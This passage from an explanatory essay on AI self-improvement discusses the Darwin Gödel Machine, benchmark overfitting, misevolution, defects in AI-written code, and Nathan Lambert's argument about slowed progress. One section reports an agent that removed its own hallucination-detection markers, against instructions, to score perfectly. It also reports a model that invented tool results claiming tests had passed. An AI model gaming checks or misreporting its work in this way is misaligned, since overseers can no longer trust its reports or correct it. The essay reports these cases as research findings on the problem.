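These results show real correction, but the information behind it came from outside the generator. The best image verifier had trained on all 60,000 real digits, and the researchers chose the best summaries by comparing them with summaries written by humans. Through thousands of yes-or-no answers, the generator was learning what the verifier had learned from real data. Yi and colleagues also say that their image verifier tended to reject the kinds of pictures that were harder to generate, so a filter that raises average quality can speed up the loss of rare cases.

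### Agents that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps its language model's weights fixed and changes only the code around the model, which sets what tools the model has and how it goes about a task. The system began with a simple coding agent that could run commands and view or overwrite files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked a parent agent from its archive. A separate language model read the records of the parent's failures and suggested one improvement, which the parent then wrote into a copy of its own code.

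The experiments used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, the harder one, agents fix reported problems in real software. Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. Each new agent first tried ten tasks, to show that it could still edit code. Agents that passed tried 50 more, and on SWE-bench the most promising ones went on to a total of 200.

In the SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, and the system discarded the rest. If a single agent had adopted every edit, it would have had less than a 4% chance of still being able to edit code after five of them. Because the system discarded broken agents, each fatal edit wasted only one attempt, and the system needed about two attempts for each working agent.

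The success rate also suggests that better agents make fewer mistakes. In a second version of the experiment, the original agent did all the editing and never improved at it. Only 32.5% of the agents it produced could still edit code. This is one of the few measurements of how competence affects the error rate, although it comes from short runs.

The agents that survived improved considerably. The best one learned to view part of a file at a time, replace a single piece of text instead of the whole file, and choose the best of several attempts at a task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its features.

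| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Next parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive is the closest to a single line of descent. It always continued from its latest version that could still edit code, even if that version scored lower than its parent, so its check stopped fatal errors but missed all the milder ones. It gained three percentage points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. The same kind of agent, making the same kind of edits, gained 30 and 24 points when it could go back to earlier versions. This is the best evidence so far that accumulated mistakes can cancel out the gains from self-modification, and that keeping earlier versions is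 a simple way to prevent this.

Always choosing the best agent worked less well than the full system, because a lower score sometimes precedes a higher one. The ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their own parents. A rule that allowed no decline would have discarded them. The full system instead favours agents that have high scores or few working descendants. It weights each agent by

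1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its new versions that could still edit code. An agent that solves half of the tasks and has four such descendants gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker but unexplored agent.

### How much of the improvement was real

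The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that the system had used to compare agents, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The original agent scored almost the same on both, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the wider test. Such a drop is expected when the same tasks are used both to choose the best agent and to measure its performance.

The rest of the gain was real, but some of it depended on the language model. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. The best Polyglot agent was developed with o3-mini, and it beat the original by only 1.2 or 1.3 points when run with two other models. Differences that small could easily be chance, although Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the improvements as general. The Polyglot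 agent's edits may have compensated for particular weaknesses of o3-mini.

One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the paper leaves open whether a longer run would have kept improving. In the version where the original agent did all the editing, gains tapered off quickly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that most self-improvement loops level off early. In a method called Self-Refine, for example, a model revises its own answers and stops improving after a few rounds. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine never changes, so its abilities also limit what better tools can achieve. Such a plateau can occur without a build-up of mistakes, because the system may run out of useful changes to the parts it can edit.

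Later systems change what the agent can edit or how the system chooses a parent. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, a measure much like the lineage exponent in Harris's model. An agent with a poor score of its own could therefore still be chosen as a parent if its descendants do well.

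The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change its own archive or its rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) says that newer systems, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure that modifies them, as the earlier Gödel Agent could, and that they have improved their performance in several fields. This brings them closer to recursive self-improvement in Pu and colleagues' strict sense, but a bad edit to that procedure can spoil all later edits instead of only one branch of the tree.

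### When an edit defeats the check

A smaller experiment by Zhang, Hu and colleagues shows how a self-edit can make the check useless. The language model in their agent sometimes wrote a tool command and a made-up result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix this.

To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating tool use. After 150 rounds, one agent had legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2, partly by finding and removing the invented tool calls. Another had scored 2 after only two edits. It had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector had nothing to find even though the model could still pretend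 to use tools.

Selection favours this harmful change because the agent with it earned the highest score. The researchers noticed the trick by reading the edited code. They had hidden the detector from the agents, and report that such tricks were more common when the agents could see it. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their main experiments.

Agents can also become less safe without tampering with a test. Shao and colleagues (2025) coined the word "misevolution" for cases in which an agent loses safety or skill as it updates itself. They studied agents that update their model, memory, tools or working procedures, and found that even those built on leading models of the time could be affected. Agents could introduce security holes into tools they made and reused, and accumulated memories could weaken an agent's safety training. Suppose, for example, that a customer-service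 agent remembers that refunds usually earned it high ratings. It may begin to offer refunds nobody asked for, and the resulting high ratings will strengthen the habit.

Misevolution is the kind of accumulation that matters for goals, because each update builds on experience that earlier updates shaped, and the feedback the agent receives measures something other than safety. Gong and colleagues' example, in which an agent saves an unsafe shortcut as a skill, follows the same pattern.

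### AI-written code and research in 2026

Most AI work on AI development still goes through people. He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that output per developer had doubled with the help of AI, while merge and revert rates had stayed flat. A merge adds a proposed change to the shared code, and a revert rolls back that single change.

A flat revert rate suggests that AI-written changes don't have far more visible mistakes than human ones, since developers would probably undo a larger share of them if they did. But at a constant rate, twice as many changes still means twice as many faulty ones. Suppose a developer used to make 100 changes a month, of which two were reverted, and now makes 200, of which four are. If each change also adds 0.1 hidden defects on average, new hidden defects rise from 10 to 20 a month. Unless the developer also doubles the effort spent looking for them, more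 will remain in the code.

Reverts can't show whether this is happening, because nobody reverts a change whose fault they haven't noticed. The revert rate could even stay flat because people have less time to look. He and colleagues' result therefore shows that the correction of visible errors has kept up with output, but not whether hidden errors are accumulating. Finding that out would require counting the faults discovered long after the merge.

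Research is harder to check than code. In two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, AI agents did the engineering for open-ended research projects, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete the technical work and still reach conclusions that an expert would not accept. The researchers' review was a form of outside correction. Without it, another AI system that built on the results could have carried their flaws into its own work.

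### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Self-improvement could also slow down even if no errors accumulate. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to developing their successors, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential because friction will offset much of the benefit.

One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single measurable number, while good researchers balance many goals. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training a model comes from getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. A gain that makes the model worse at other things resembles a self-edit that passes its test but does harm the test doesn't measure.

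Another is that adding agents has diminishing returns. Lambert appeals to Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a job gets when many workers share it. If a share f of the work can be divided among N workers and the rest can't, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

When 90% of the work can be shared among agents, ten agents finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, and 100 agents finish 9.2 times as fast. Even 10,000 agents can't quite finish ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. Lambert thinks that human supervision, the intuition of the best researchers and the time needed to run experiments make up much of this remainder. He mentions company politics as a smaller obstacle, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Similar agents also tend to propose similar solutions, as Gurkan and colleagues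 found in their small programs, so the extra agents may repeat work.

In lossy self-improvement, as in Kruel's argument, the gains shrink while the mistakes stay as they are. Despite the word "lossy", Lambert predicts only slower progress, with no loss of ability from one version to the next.

The main weakness of Lambert's argument is that the share of work that needs humans may shrink. If AI systems took over half of the remaining 10%, the maximum speed-up would double from 10 to 20 times. A reader of his essay objects that models will create ever better training data for themselves in mathematics, then in programming and physics. This is most plausible in mathematics, where a program can check a proof exactly, so verifier bias is hardly a problem. It is less plausible for judging which research questions are worth asking, the skill Lambert expects to remain scarce.

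AI developers' own reports of faster work deserve some weight, since developers can see how their systems are built and outsiders mostly can't. Lambert writes that coding assistants have made much of AI research easier, and he expects rapid progress for a year or more. But both he and his critics expect faster engineering at this stage. He writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential", referring to the S-shaped curve of a process that speeds up and then levels off. Reports of acceleration also describe how much work gets done, so a developer could truthfully report twice the output while hidden defects were building up in the code.
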